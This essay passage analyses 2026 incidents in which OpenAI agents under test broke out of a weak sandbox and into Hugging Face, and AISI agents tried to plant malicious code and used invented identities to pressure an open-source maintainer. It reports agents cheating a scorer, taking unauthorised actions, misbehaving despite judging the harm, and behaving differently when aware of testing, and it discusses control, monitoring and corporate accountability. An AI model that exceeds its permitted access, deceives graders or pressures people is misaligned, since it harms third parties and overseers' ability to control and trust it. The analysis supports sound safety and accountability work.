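If OpenAI had run the same models on a network with no route to the outside, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face. Stopping the tests on 27 June, or not resuming them on 7 July, would also have prevented this attack. OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses, which examines agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it makes this claim in hindsight, about a system it expanded after the event. An alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, which nobody did in June. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

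Sound containment would therefore have protected Hugging Face, but the agents would still have spent the week trying to deceive the scorer. A test is also much easier to seal off than a product, because customers want agents that can read their email, use the web and change their files. An agent with those powers can do harm without escaping from anything.

If OpenAI had kept the weak environment but used a well-aligned model, the agent would have reported that its task was impossible and stopped, without breaking into anything. That is true almost by definition, but it is much harder to say whether anyone can train such a model reliably. OpenAI has only indirect evidence. In preliminary experiments, it gave its models the standing instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, which tell an agent to stay within bounds. The models' tendency to compromise off-limits systems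 fell by a factor of more than 100.

If that reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have been left. Seven agents working without the others might have achieved little, but a single agent found the first working credentials and the first way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's experiment also doesn't clearly support either reading. A security practitioner could call the instructions a safeguard that OpenAI left out. An alignment researcher could answer that the instructions work by changing how the model behaves, and that a model which respects other people's property only when reminded is not well aligned.

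A third possibility is to fix the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Without the broken tasks, most of the agents involved would have had little reason to cheat. But people often give agents impossible jobs by accident. The first sign of trouble, in May, came from an agent that had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it could not open.

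Any of these changes might have protected Hugging Face, so asking which failure was the real cause makes little sense. But a company could make some of them sooner than others. OpenAI could have disconnected a network within a day, whereas nobody yet knows how to train a capable model that will never behave this way.

### The AI Security Institute's own incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident later the same month. Its *Incident Report* says that AISI deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Between 25 and 28 July, its agents made 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In ten of those attempts, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took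 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Judging which model is more likely to misbehave would also require knowing how many attempts each one made.

In the most serious part of the incident, AISI's agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code, as Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real harm, according to the technical report that Willison quotes. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and quickly ended the tests, so it caught its agents sooner than OpenAI had caught its own.

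AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them had to break out of anything in this case. The security reading is still useful, because a human red team would not start work without written limits. Pinsent Masons reports that AISI listed five factors that may have contributed, including that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online.

An agent without such limits might have taken the maintainer for part of the exercise. AISI later tested that explanation by replaying the scenario (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). Mythos 5 attacked no less often when it was told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. Yet when researchers asked the model about the attack separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. The model could evidently make the right judgement and not act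 on it, much like the agents that called the Hugging Face attack out of scope and then joined it. This is better evidence for the alignment reading than anything in the OpenAI inquiry, because AISI changed one fact and measured the result.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, which suggests training can help. Their output also more often included remarks that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside a test.

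### A middle position

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that each community has seen something the other has missed. They have long described AI as a "normal technology" that society can manage with the kinds of tools it has used for earlier ones. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI's protection was inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but disagree that OpenAI only had to apply what security people have known for 30 years. They write that controlling agents is an unsolved problem and that today's methods will stop working unless research keeps up with the models.

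They accept the AI safety community's call for urgent action but expect an extra dollar to achieve more if spent on control, which limits what an untrustworthy agent can do, than on alignment. They want research on better control methods, tools that let companies apply existing research, and changes inside companies so that people use those tools. They also want the law to make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do.

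They don't accept that an agent outside human control is catastrophic in itself. They would rather identify specific dangers, such as hacking or biological weapons, and build defences against each. This won't satisfy someone who expects a very capable AI to find ways of causing harm that nobody has listed. The July incidents can't settle the disagreement, because both sides already counted hacking as a danger.

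This middle position is closer to the security side because it treats the incidents mainly as a security problem. Part of the AI safety community is also closer to this position than the essay's description of the two camps suggests. Redwood Research, for instance, has studied AI control for years.

Their preference for control depends on being able to see what agents are doing. Kapoor and Narayanan find it reassuring that agents began to misbehave while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. The Hugging Face evidence supports them on both points. However, people can only count the incidents they find, and they would miss any that agents concealed well. OpenAI was slow to find the Medicare break-in, even though there is no sign that the agent tried to hide it. If agents learn to reason covertly, monitoring will become less useful, and it will matter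 more whether they are inclined to misbehave.

The essay acknowledges that its authors had paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing models, as opposed to releasing them, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

### Blame and the word "rogue"

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, think the argument over the agents' behaviour mostly benefits OpenAI. By November a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating the incident. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who start by asking why the model misbehaved may help the company's defence by treating the break-in as new and unforeseeable. Nguyen and colleagues would first ask who set the agents' goals, who loosened the rules and who let the tests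 continue. They count 64 days from the first warning, on 26 May, to the day OpenAI found the last version of its research model still running. They also point out that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

Higgins made a similar complaint about the word "rogue", but Nguyen and colleagues support theirs with a detailed timeline. One entry misleadingly links the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the 27 June alert, whereas Wijk and colleagues counted activity on a board that agents created on 8 July. The staff who dismissed the June alert were looking at an earlier message board, so those figures don't measure how much they ignored.

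They also write that nothing suggests the agents could not be controlled. That is right in that OpenAI eventually shut them down. But staff tried to fix the problem on 5 and 6 July without stopping the agents for good, and within days of the restart the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet. Partial controls were clearly not enough, though a company that knew this could have chosen stronger ones.

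The scope of the METR and Redwood inquiry gives their warning some force. The inquiry is the most detailed independent account of the incident, but it covers only what the agents did and wrote, not whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. For the managers' decisions, readers must rely mainly on OpenAI's own report. That report includes the decision of 27 June, and in it OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

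However, investigators can study the models' behaviour and still hold the people in charge responsible. OpenAI's staff designed the training that sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, decided how persistent the research model should be, and left out the instructions that later cut its bad behaviour a hundredfold. An investigator who asked only about the sandbox and the missed alerts would overlook these decisions.
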